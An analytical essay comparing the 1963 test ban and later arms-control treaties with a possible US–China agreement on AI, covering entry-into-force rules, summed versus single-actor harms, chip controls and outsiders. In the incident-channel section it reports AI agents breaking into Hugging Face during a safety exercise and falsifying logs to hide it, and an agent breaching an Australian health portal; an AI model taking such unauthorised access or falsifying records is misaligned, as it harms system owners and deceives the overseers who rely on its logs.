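Some diplomats and scholars think the leading powers should agree first and let other states follow. Johnson (2009) argues for this in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the CTBT negotiations, citing three earlier treaties. To take effect, the 1963 treaty needed ratification only by its founders, the NPT by its three sponsors and any 40 other states, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 by any 65 states. The NPT took effect in 1970 and had 189 parties by the end of 2008. Johnson thinks it would probably never have taken effect if its negotiators had required ratification by every state with nuclear capabilities.

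A small group can also settle terms faster, and no outsider can hold up the result. Once a treaty is working, states lose more by staying out. The Clinton administration overcame opposition to the chemical weapons treaty in the US Senate in 1997 by arguing that Americans would lose posts and influence if the treaty started without them. Each new member also leaves the remaining holdouts more isolated, as China probably found when France decided to join the NPT.

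The opposing view is that no state should bind itself until every state able to break the ban has done the same. Leading powers write agreements that suit them and tend to want to stop a race while they are ahead, which gives other states a reason to refuse. India complained in 1996, much as France and China had in 1963, that a test ban would freeze states' nuclear weapons development at different levels. The holdouts can go on building while the members hold back, until the members question why they should stay. By then the leading powers have also lost their best means of bargaining, which was to offer their own restraint in exchange for that of others.

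Michael Weston, Britain's negotiator, feared that a treaty any 65 states could bring into force might leave out every state that mattered. British officials also thought a strict rule for entry into force would reassure Pakistan, which could sign knowing that the treaty would not bind it until India had ratified too. India would then be the only one outside, and they hoped it would give in.

### Summed harm and single-actor harm

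A public good is something everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had usually added up individual contributions to find how much of the good was provided. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that sometimes the smallest contribution decides what everyone gets, as the weakest link decides the strength of a chain. In other cases only the largest counts, because one success is enough.

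Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applies similar categories to problems between states. Climate change depends on states' total emissions. A review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, notes that the world could limit climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, because they emit so little. Eradicating smallpox required every country to succeed, since one country with the disease could reinfect the rest. A single capable state could deflect an asteroid for everybody.

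The public good a treaty provides by forbidding something is the absence of a harm. A summed harm is the total of what each state does, so every state's restraint reduces it in proportion. Worldwide fallout was a summed harm, and France and China produced only a small part of it. A single-actor harm is one that any unrestrained state can cause alone, such as the accidental release of an engineered virus. Some people fear that an advanced AI system could also cause a harm of this kind.

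### A worked example

Suppose five states can cause a harm that grows in proportion to their total activity, and two of them cause 80 per cent of it. If those two sign an agreement to stop and keep it, the harm falls by 80 per cent. The three outsiders would have to increase their activity fivefold to cancel the gain.

Suppose instead that each of the five states has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster alone over the next ten years, independently of the others. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the total risk is 41 per cent. If two states become perfectly safe, the risk from the other three is still 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). If the chance for each of those three then rose from 10 to just over 16 per cent, the total risk would return to 41 per cent.

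The table shows what happens as more states join, assuming that the two leading powers join first, that each causes 40 per cent of the summed harm, and that the other three cause the rest in equal shares.

| States that have joined | Summed harm remaining (per cent) | Risk of a single-actor disaster (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 41 |
| 1 | 60 | 34 |
| 2 | 20 | 27 |
| 3 | 13 | 19 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 |
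| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last three signatures add little when the harm is the sum of what all the states do. If one state acting alone can cause the harm, the last signature cuts the risk most, by 10 percentage points, compared with fewer than 7 for the first.

This result depends on the five states being equally dangerous. In each row below, the risk starts at 41 per cent, but the two leading powers account for a different share of it.

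| Chance for each leading power (per cent) | Chance for each of the other three (per cent) | Risk before the agreement (per cent) | Risk after the two leading powers join (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 41 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 41 | 27 |
| 2 | 15 | 41 | 39 |

Two powers can therefore remove most of the risk of a harm that one actor could cause alone if they are much more likely than anyone else to cause it, for instance because only they have the technology. This may not last. If the others catch up until each has a 10 per cent chance of causing the harm, the overall risk rises from 3 to 27 per cent, even though the leading powers have kept their promises.

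If the leading powers are more careful than the rest, an agreement between them achieves almost nothing.

An agreement may also change what the outsiders do. If they mostly copy the leading powers, restraint by those powers will slow them down too. Cutting each outsider's chance from 10 to 5 per cent would reduce the remaining risk from 27 to 14 per cent. If the outsiders see an opening to overtake the leading powers, their chances will rise instead.

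### Whether the others will follow

Starting small works best if other states join later, but they have a reason to stay out when the harm is the sum of what every state does. Suppose there are five equal states, and each one that restrains itself loses 1 unit but brings every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. No state would act alone, because it would lose more than it gained. Two states acting together would each gain 0.8, which is still less than the 1 they gave up. Three would each gain 1.2, so a treaty among three is worthwhile.

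A fourth state, however, does better outside, where it gains 1.2 and gives up nothing. Inside, it would gain 1.6 but give up 1, leaving 0.6. The treaty therefore stops at three members, although every state would end up with 1.0 if all five joined. It is stable at three because if one member left, the other two would have no reason to continue.

An agreement between two powers lasts only if each gains enough from the other's restraint to offset what it gives up. The superpowers were in that position in 1963 because they had produced most of the fallout and could keep testing underground.

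Incentives to join are different when one state's failure can spoil the result, a situation known as the weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer found that people are less inclined to leave the work to others under this rule, because anyone who fails to contribute spoils the outcome for everyone, including themselves. The theory predicts the least free riding under this rule and the most when only the largest contribution counts. Laboratory experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed it.

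A state that could cause a disaster alone would usually suffer from it too, which gives it a reason to join a treaty to prevent it. France and China had no such reason over fallout. But this reason helps only if the state believes the danger is real and fears the disaster more than it wants whatever the treaty forbids. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) uses simple game theory to identify circumstances in which rational players would guarantee a catastrophe that they had a collective interest in avoiding.

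### The CTBT's 44 states

The CTBT takes effect 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it, according to Hansard (1996). In Johnson's account, the negotiators paid little attention to when the treaty should take effect until 1996, probably because the same question had resolved itself late in the chemical weapons talks. Japan wanted 30 ratifications, and Australia and Indonesia suggested 60. Britain, Russia and China wanted to be sure of eight states: the five recognised nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan.

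Listing just those eight would have seemed to give India, Israel and Pakistan a special status, which Egypt and others opposed. In May 1996 the chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed a list of the 37 states that were to host certain monitoring stations. India called this coercion and withdrew its stations from the network.

The final formula covers the eight without singling them out. According to *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, an analysis of the CTBT's annexes, a state is on the list if it belonged to the Geneva disarmament conference on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session and had a nuclear power or research reactor. Israel had become a member only the day before. The formula also covers Bangladesh, Colombia, Peru and many other states that nobody expected to test.

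Each of the 44 states on the list has a veto. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be about 10 per cent. The decisions are not independent, however, because some holdouts are waiting for others. Around 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that Pakistan had said it would sign once India did, and that Egypt and Israel had linked their approval to a Middle East peace settlement. In 2026 nine of the 44 ratifications were still missing.

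The United States had proposed that if the treaty had not taken effect after two years, and all five nuclear powers had ratified it, the states that had ratified could meet and waive the requirement that the other listed states ratify. The other negotiators did not adopt this proposal. The treaty does allow states that have ratified to hold conferences after three years, but UNODA's *History of the Treaty* describes the task of these conferences as examining how far the requirements have been met.

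Johnson, who had campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace, argues that Britain, Russia and China would have accepted a looser rule. Her evidence includes a former American official's memory of a Russian memo. It reportedly suggested that if the Geneva talks failed, the five nuclear powers should sign the treaty themselves and then open it to others, as the founders had done in 1963. She treats this cautiously because few of the negotiators knew of the memo.

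A rule requiring ratification by only the five nuclear-weapon states would also have failed to bring the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty into force, because the United States and China have never ratified it. A rule based only on the number of ratifications would have brought it into force long ago, but neither country would be bound by it, so inspectors would still have no right to visit Nevada or Lop Nor. Johnson suggests that looser rules put more pressure on states to join, as happened in Washington with the chemical weapons treaty. That might have helped the test ban, but its Senate opponents in 1999 doubted that anyone could verify it or that the American arsenal would stay reliable under it. A different entry-into-force rule would not have resolved either doubt.

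The CTBT's holdouts have done less damage than its strict entry-into-force rule suggested they could. The recognised nuclear powers stopped testing without waiting for India or Pakistan, and they did not resume when newcomers carried out a few underground tests. The monitoring network also operates even though the treaty is not in force. In October 2006 it detected North Korea's first test, which yielded less than a kiloton, and two weeks later a station in Canada, about 7,000 kilometres away, recorded radioactive xenon from the test.

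### The missile treaties and China

A state outside a treaty limiting weapons may cause no disaster and add little to the world's total stock, but still make the treaty unattractive to a member that has to defend itself against that state.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China remained free to build such missiles and did so. At first this mattered little to the United States, which was mainly worried about Soviet missiles aimed at Europe and could still put missiles on ships and aircraft in the Pacific. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries to join the ban, without success. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told senators that about 95 per cent of the missiles in China's rocket force would break the treaty if China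 belonged to it.

The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. The legal reason it gave was that a Russian missile broke the treaty's limits, but President Trump had also complained about China, which was outside the treaty. The dispute over the missile might have ended the treaty by itself, so the case is only partial evidence that a state outside an agreement can bring it down.

New START, which took effect in 2011, is clearer evidence. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries own about 86 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). That is more than the leading powers' share of the summed harm in the worked example. Yet when the treaty expired in February 2026, Washington was not interested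 in Putin's offer to keep its limits for a time. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* explains that the United States did not want to restrict itself while China was building up.

American planners compare their own forces with Russia's and China's combined. If the United States and Russia each deploy 1,550 warheads and China deploys 200, the Americans face about 13 per cent more warheads than they have. If China deploys 1,000, they face about 65 per cent more. The United States and Russia would still have three-quarters of the three countries' deployed warheads, but the limit of 1,550 would look much worse to American planners.

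China could probably accept New START's limits without giving up any of its current weapons. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to exceed 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loads every launcher. Beijing objects to taking on equal duties with a smaller arsenal. Chinese officials say the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first.

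On 25 September 2026 the White House called for talks among the United States, Russia and China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026). In November, on the day of the Shenzhen summit, which set no limits on weapons, Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up. He called this "a hard thing to do". Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's own statement that day did not repeat China's demand for deep cuts first. That may be a sign of flexibility, but a single omission is weak evidence. Russian officials have wanted Britain and France in any wider talks, but both, like China, have been reluctant because their arsenals are smaller.

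Washington and Moscow could tolerate China's absence while its forces were too small to affect the balance between them. Neither treaty adjusted its limits as those forces grew. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 shows that negotiators can plan for such growth. France and Italy refused its limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so Britain, the United States and Japan kept the right to build more if other countries' new ships threatened their security. Such a clause gives members an alternative to accepting a growing disadvantage or leaving the treaty, though it also lets a holdout's build-up loosen the limits for every member.

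### The Moscow–Washington hotline

On 20 June 1963, six weeks before they signed the test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications line. During the Cuban crisis their messages had sometimes taken hours to arrive. The Soviet Union agreed to set up similar lines with France in 1966 and Britain in 1967.

France and Britain's absence from the first hotline agreement did no harm, because Washington and Moscow could reach each other in a crisis whether or not Paris and London had lines of their own. Among five states, any two can benefit from a line without waiting for the other nine pairs, and no state gains an advantage over the members by staying out.

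Governments have used the same approach for missile launches. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States and Russia have agreed to notify each other before certain launches, as have China and Russia, but that the United States and China have no such agreement. The United States and Russia also run centres that exchange messages around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to assure Russia that the American defensive posture was not aimed at it.

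Some agreements between the United States and Russia do not limit weapons, so a Chinese build-up gives neither side a reason to leave them. Kommersant lists several that remained in force after New START expired, including a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war.

A direct line between two governments still depends on both wanting it. American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China did not continue the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. It gave Washington advance notice of missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026 but has rejected calls to commit to giving such notice. Russia's agreements with both countries cannot make up for this, because when Beijing warns Moscow of a launch, Washington does not learn that it is only a test.

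## What the case implies for a US–China agreement on AI

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and warn each other of serious accidents. They had not agreed to limit anything, so the arrangement resembles the 1963 hotline more than the test ban. Some researchers and company executives want to go much further. Any limit would raise the problem France and China posed in 1963, because other countries could keep doing what the two leading powers had given up.

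### Where the talks stand

The current talks date from May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. American and Chinese officials had met about AI in Geneva two years earlier, but they never held a second round.

Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

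In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had been launched. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. He described both efforts as just beginning, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

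Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance. The White House did publish the narrower understanding that Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

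The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and Beijing was threatening countermeasures.

The quarrel over chips matters to the safety talks because the same officials may be handling both. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, write that the two governments' trade negotiators now coordinate the AI agenda. The scholars see this as practical, since the trade teams meet often, and expect the talks to lean towards export controls. But the arrangement also makes it easier for either side to suspend the talks during a trade dispute, as China did with nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the trade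 truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their armed forces are also talking more. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington at the start of November, and that work on a memorandum to prevent accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

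Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the United States and China can achieve together, because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

### What an incident channel would need

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even for the modest channel, both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into computers in either country. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a recent case in which nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise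 and falsified logs to hide it.

Washington and Moscow kept leaks from underground nuclear tests secret, which suggests a problem with a confidential US–China channel on AI accidents. The two governments may also find it convenient to stay silent about accidents they learn of through the channel, especially when publicity would strengthen demands for regulation. Triolo says the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information, which gives both governments another reason to keep its contents secret.

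An AI incident could harm countries outside the agreement. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A US–China warning system would not oblige anyone to tell Australia about a similar incident.

### Who could build advanced AI outside an agreement

At a press conference on 20 November, Trump portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That is roughly right for the most capable models but less so for the next tier of models. How many other countries matter depends on what an agreement forbids.

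Laws and proposals often set thresholds for AI models based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The table below shows how many Nvidia H100 chips, introduced in 2022, would be needed to reach each of four such thresholds in 30 days. It assumes that each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed and that training runs at 40 per cent of that. Newer chips are several times faster, so fewer would be needed. Two of the thresholds come from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

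| Operations in training | Where the threshold comes from | H100 chips needed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's draft would monitor training above this | about 10 |
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft would ban training above this | about 1,000 |
| 10^25 | The EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above this | about 10,000 |
| 10^26 | California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above this | about 100,000 |

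Universities and medium-sized companies in many countries could obtain a thousand chips. A ban at that level would need dozens of governments to cooperate, while a limit at 10^26 would for now affect few organisations outside the United States and China.

France is one of the countries in between. Mistral, a company in Paris, trains its own models and in June 2025 announced a data centre south of the city with 18,000 newer Nvidia chips. On the same assumptions, these could carry out between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in a month. South Korea has paid several groups of companies to build national models and in October 2025 announced plans to obtain more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. The United Arab Emirates has its own laboratories and is working with American companies on a very large data centre. Canada, Japan and Israel also have companies that train advanced models. Britain is a special case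 because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

Computing capacity is much more concentrated than talent. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for everyone else. These proportions are rough, because the sample covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and Chinese operators disclose little. They are also more than a year old, and new capacity is being built very quickly.

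Nearly all of the AI computing capacity outside China runs on chips designed by American companies, but other countries help make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's best chips with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. Washington therefore needs the cooperation of several countries that would not take part in a bilateral negotiation.

American rules already affect other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a reposted news report, the November rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from renting the chips abroad.

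### How far behind the others are

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the leading Chinese models are about 6 to 7 months behind the leading American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if China could not follow the United States. Following saves Chinese laboratories time because they can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that others have already shown to work, and read published research. They may also gain from smuggled chips or stolen secrets.

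For countries with less computing power, the more important gap is between the best models and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed by about three months on average. A government or company that can't train an advanced model can therefore often run one a few months after the best models reach that level, with far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

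### Three proposals

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, starts with a coalition led by the United States and China, as the test ban started with three governments, and is open to other countries. Members would ban training above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, a 2023 model. They would also restrict research that could make AI much more capable or the limits harder to verify. Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to operate under monitoring. At the speeds assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned level.

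The draft would encourage other countries to join by offering them access to chips and to permitted uses of AI. It would restrain those that stayed out by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. If a state came close to building superintelligence, members could take "protective actions" against it whether or not it had signed. These could include sabotage by cyberattack and, in extreme cases, military force to destroy hardware.

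Threatening force against holdouts goes far beyond the 1963 treaty, which only denied outsiders help. The threat is consistent with MIRI's view that one superintelligent system could kill everyone, since on that view a treaty that tolerated a single holdout would fail. But the threat would be hard to carry out against the countries that matter most, because Russia, Britain, France, India and Israel all have nuclear weapons. In 1964 the United States decided not to attack China's nuclear sites, even though China had not yet tested a bomb.

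Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, favour parallel national safety work, in which each country tests and regulates its own companies' models and the governments share what they learn without making their restraint depend on a treaty. Neither country has to inspect the other, and a third can join by doing the same work. This approach would probably reduce accidents, which governments have their own reasons to prevent, but it offers less protection against a race. The parallel suspension of nuclear tests that began in 1958 also had no treaty, and it lasted less than three years.

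An author at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, advises the United States to talk to China without signing anything. The argument is strongest where no one can verify a promise. An American company would have to keep a promise that American courts could enforce, but Washington might never find out whether a Chinese laboratory had kept it. Talking still helps each side understand what the other fears. The weakness is that governments can end informal talks without penalty, and without agreed limits neither country gains anything from the other's restraint.

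The Trump administration's position is closest to this. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, calls for binding rules, but at home. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, he wants Congress to let the government halt development of a model that has become too powerful to contain, and to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train successors. On the same day, the heads of OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

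ChinaTalk's analysis gives some support to the United States acting alone. It finds that limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of new models would shrink the lead even less, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. If this is right, the United States does not need an agreement with China before it regulates its own companies, but it would still need one to reduce the danger from Chinese models.

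### Summed harm or single-actor harm

Some harms from AI probably add up across countries, as worldwide fallout did. The damage from criminals using AI models for fraud or hacking, for example, grows with the number of capable models and users, so a US–China agreement covering most of them would help even if France or South Korea stayed out.

A single actor could cause most of the dangers that lead people to propose a treaty. Amodei names loss of control over AI systems and their use to make biological weapons. He writes that in a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", the size of the risk depends on the precautions each of them takes. The Hugging Face attack was a small example, caused by one company's systems during a single exercise. Safer behaviour elsewhere would not have prevented it.

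Nobody has shown that an AI system could cause a worldwide catastrophe by itself, and experts disagree about how likely that is. A government that doubts the danger will see a treaty much as de Gaulle saw the test ban, as a limit on its power that brings little protection. Convincing outside governments of the danger may therefore do more to bring them in than any payment or penalty.

### Hidden training

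An AI training run, like an underground nuclear test, is harder to detect from a distance than an atmospheric test. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Other countries can also detect a nuclear test afterwards from its radioactive debris. A trained AI model leaves no debris and is a computer file that its owner can copy, hide or move to another country. Late discovery is worse for AI than it was for testing, because a company could put a finished model to work on thousands of machines within hours. A government that detected a Chinese explosion a day afterwards still had years before China could deploy many bombs.

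Negotiators who followed the 1963 method would limit only what they could observe, such as the number of chips in large data centres. Competition could then move to whatever the agreement left unrestricted, as it moved to underground testing after 1963, when the United States tested more than before. In AI, it would probably move to research into getting more ability from the same computing power. MIRI's proposal would restrict that research too, but governments would find it much harder to police what scientists think and write than to count chips.

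Inspectors might do better than this suggests, because training a frontier AI model still takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that governments can find. The dispute over inspecting underground tests also rested partly on a technical error. But the United States and China have not settled their argument about a suspected nuclear test in 2020, despite decades of nuclear test monitoring, and AI monitoring has hardly begun.

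### Private firms

Governments carried out every nuclear test before 1963, so the test ban directly restrained those responsible for testing. Private companies build most advanced AI, but a treaty between governments could still cover them. The test ban required each party to prevent the banned tests anywhere under its "jurisdiction or control", and an AI treaty could use the same wording. The United States would then need a domestic law to make its companies comply.

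American generals resisted a test ban, whereas several heads of AI companies are asking for limits on their own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must make models more capable at a slower rate so that safety work can keep up. In November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for a new model by at least six weeks.

Such delays set a company back when its rivals do not match them. Amodei said American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of one company's lead, but only about a fifth of the 6 to 7 months that separate the United States and China. Competition from other American companies may therefore put more pressure on an American laboratory than competition from China does, and an international treaty would not relieve that pressure unless domestic law bound all the American companies equally.

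Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong in early December rejected the executives' calls for a slowdown. *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, put development first and would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, said scientific evidence and the market should set the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. He proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation.

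Gong's suspicion is reasonable, because a company or country that leads has more to gain from a pause than one that is catching up. Beijing and Paris voiced much the same suspicion of the test ban's founders. The Chinese experts still favoured working with the United States on safety, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, said AI systems had already begun to help improve their successors. Gao's exception for systems that escape their design limits overlaps with what Amodei fears most, so the two sides may agree more about which systems are dangerous than about how fast to develop AI.

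The number of firms also matters because companies, as well as countries, could stay outside an agreement. A country can leave a treaty only by an official act, but a company can move staff and equipment to a country that has not joined. This risk would be limited as long as large data centres take years to build and need chips that few suppliers sell.

### Control over chips

The founders of the test ban had no way to stop France from obtaining uranium, plutonium and a test site. Advanced AI depends on chips from a short supply chain that the United States and its allies largely control. Under an agreement, they could use that control to slow a country that refused to join, so its signature might not be necessary.

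Washington tried something similar with France. In April 1964 President Johnson ordered officials not to assist the French nuclear force, and in the following years the government held up sales of powerful American computers that French weapon designers wanted. In 1966 France responded with the Plan Calcul, a state programme to build a French computer industry, and in 1968 it exploded its first hydrogen bomb. The embargo at most delayed the hydrogen bomb, and it gave France another reason not to depend on the United States.

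The current controls are having a similar effect on China. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they may buy, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. Trump has acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to sell it any. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times also expect that further curbs would speed up China's self-sufficiency. If China succeeds, it could supply countries that the United States had cut off, unless it had agreed not to.

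Chip controls work best against third states if the United States and China cooperate, but controls on China itself cannot be part of an agreement in the same way. Washington now uses the same restrictions to stay ahead of China, so in a treaty it would be asking Beijing to help enforce a supply system built to hold China back. Beijing would probably demand looser controls on its own purchases in return, which American officials have said they will not give.

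Cutting off chip exports to a country also leaves it with the chips it already has, and no export rule affects a model that someone has already downloaded.

### The time others need to catch up

France and China took years to develop hydrogen bombs, but the restraint of the treaty's founders did little to slow them, because both countries were designing their own weapons. The founders also had years of warning that a new nuclear power was coming.

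AI followers move faster than nuclear followers did, but they may depend more on the leaders. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that following the United States saves China about seven months. If American companies held back their models, China would lose part of that help. The same would apply to Mistral and to South Korean laboratories, which use techniques and open-weight models developed elsewhere. A pause by the leaders could in this way slow other developers without their signing anything, which never happened with nuclear tests.

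The effect has limits, because a pause by the United States and China would leave existing models in place. A laboratory half a year behind might reach their level in not much more than a year, even without new models to copy. To go further, it would need original research and much more computing power. A two-power agreement may give negotiators a year or two in which outsiders matter little, though this is only an inference from uncertain estimates. The founders of the test ban had far longer and still didn't bring in France or China.

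Open-weight models let countries outside an agreement catch up almost immediately. If a Chinese or American company publishes a dangerous model, those countries can use it without building their own, and so can a criminal group with enough hardware. The Soviet Union, by contrast, refused to give China even one sample bomb. An agreement that restrained training but let companies publish models they had already trained would do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

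### Whether exclusion would revive the sovereignty argument

France has already applied much of its 1963 argument to AI, though this time its concern was dependence on foreign companies. President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in French AI at an AI summit he hosted in Paris in February 2025. At a meeting on European digital sovereignty in Berlin that November, he said that Europe did not want to be a "vassal" of the United States or China. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the largest powers and the largest computing companies.

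There was no US–China limit on AI for them to respond to. They objected to others deciding what technology they could have, and did not ask for the right to build dangerous systems. An agreement that capped only the most advanced training would still allow most of what they want. MIRI's threshold would restrict more of it, because it would stop a French company from training models much smaller than those American companies already sell.

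De Gaulle compared the countries that signed the test ban to people promising not to swim the Channel. The comparison would not hold for AI, because many governments do not want a hydrogen bomb but nearly all of them want AI for their economies and public services. A restriction on AI would therefore require the average signatory to give up more than the test ban did, and the United States and China could not count on a hundred countries signing quickly and isolating the holdouts.

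An agreement with the United States to restrict training and open-weight releases would be particularly difficult for China, because its AI partners could accuse it of defending a monopoly, as it accused Khrushchev of doing in 1963. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI must not become an "exclusive game" for a few countries or companies, according to *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025), in the Greek technology publication InfoCom. He promised to share open-source technology with poorer countries and proposed a world AI organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

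Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. Chinese officials would also find such a deal hard to defend at home. Soviet leaders accepted the test ban partly because it isolated China, but Xi has no comparable rival he would gain from isolating.

Other governments may still prefer a flawed bilateral agreement to none. Australia would benefit if American and Chinese companies prevented their AI agents from breaking into its health records, and it would give up nothing. Most governments were in this position when the test ban was signed in 1963. Resentment is likely to come from countries with their own AI laboratories, and from those that lose access to chips under rules they did not help write. Malaysia and Brazil already face such rules without any treaty, while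 American companies operating there are exempt, an inequality similar to the one de Gaulle objected to in the test ban.

Consulting other states would be easier than it was in 1963. The UN General Assembly decided in 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue open to every member. About 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed a declaration at the Paris AI summit, though the United States and Britain refused. These forums could not enforce a limit, but they could let outsiders comment on a draft before Washington and Beijing settled the text. Kennedy offered de Gaulle such discussions only after the negotiators had finished.

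### No finished programme to give up

The most serious problem with comparing the test ban to a US–China agreement on AI is that the two superpowers had already done most of the atmospheric testing they wanted when they agreed to stop, and neither had to give up its lead over the rest of the world. France and China also stopped only when doing so would do little harm to their programmes.

No government or company regards AI as finished in that sense. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said after Shenzhen, using his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models. The United States and China are therefore closer to France's position in 1963 than to the founders', since each thinks its most valuable work lies ahead. Outsiders may make it harder to agree on limits to training, but the United States and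 China would first have to overcome their own reasons for refusing.

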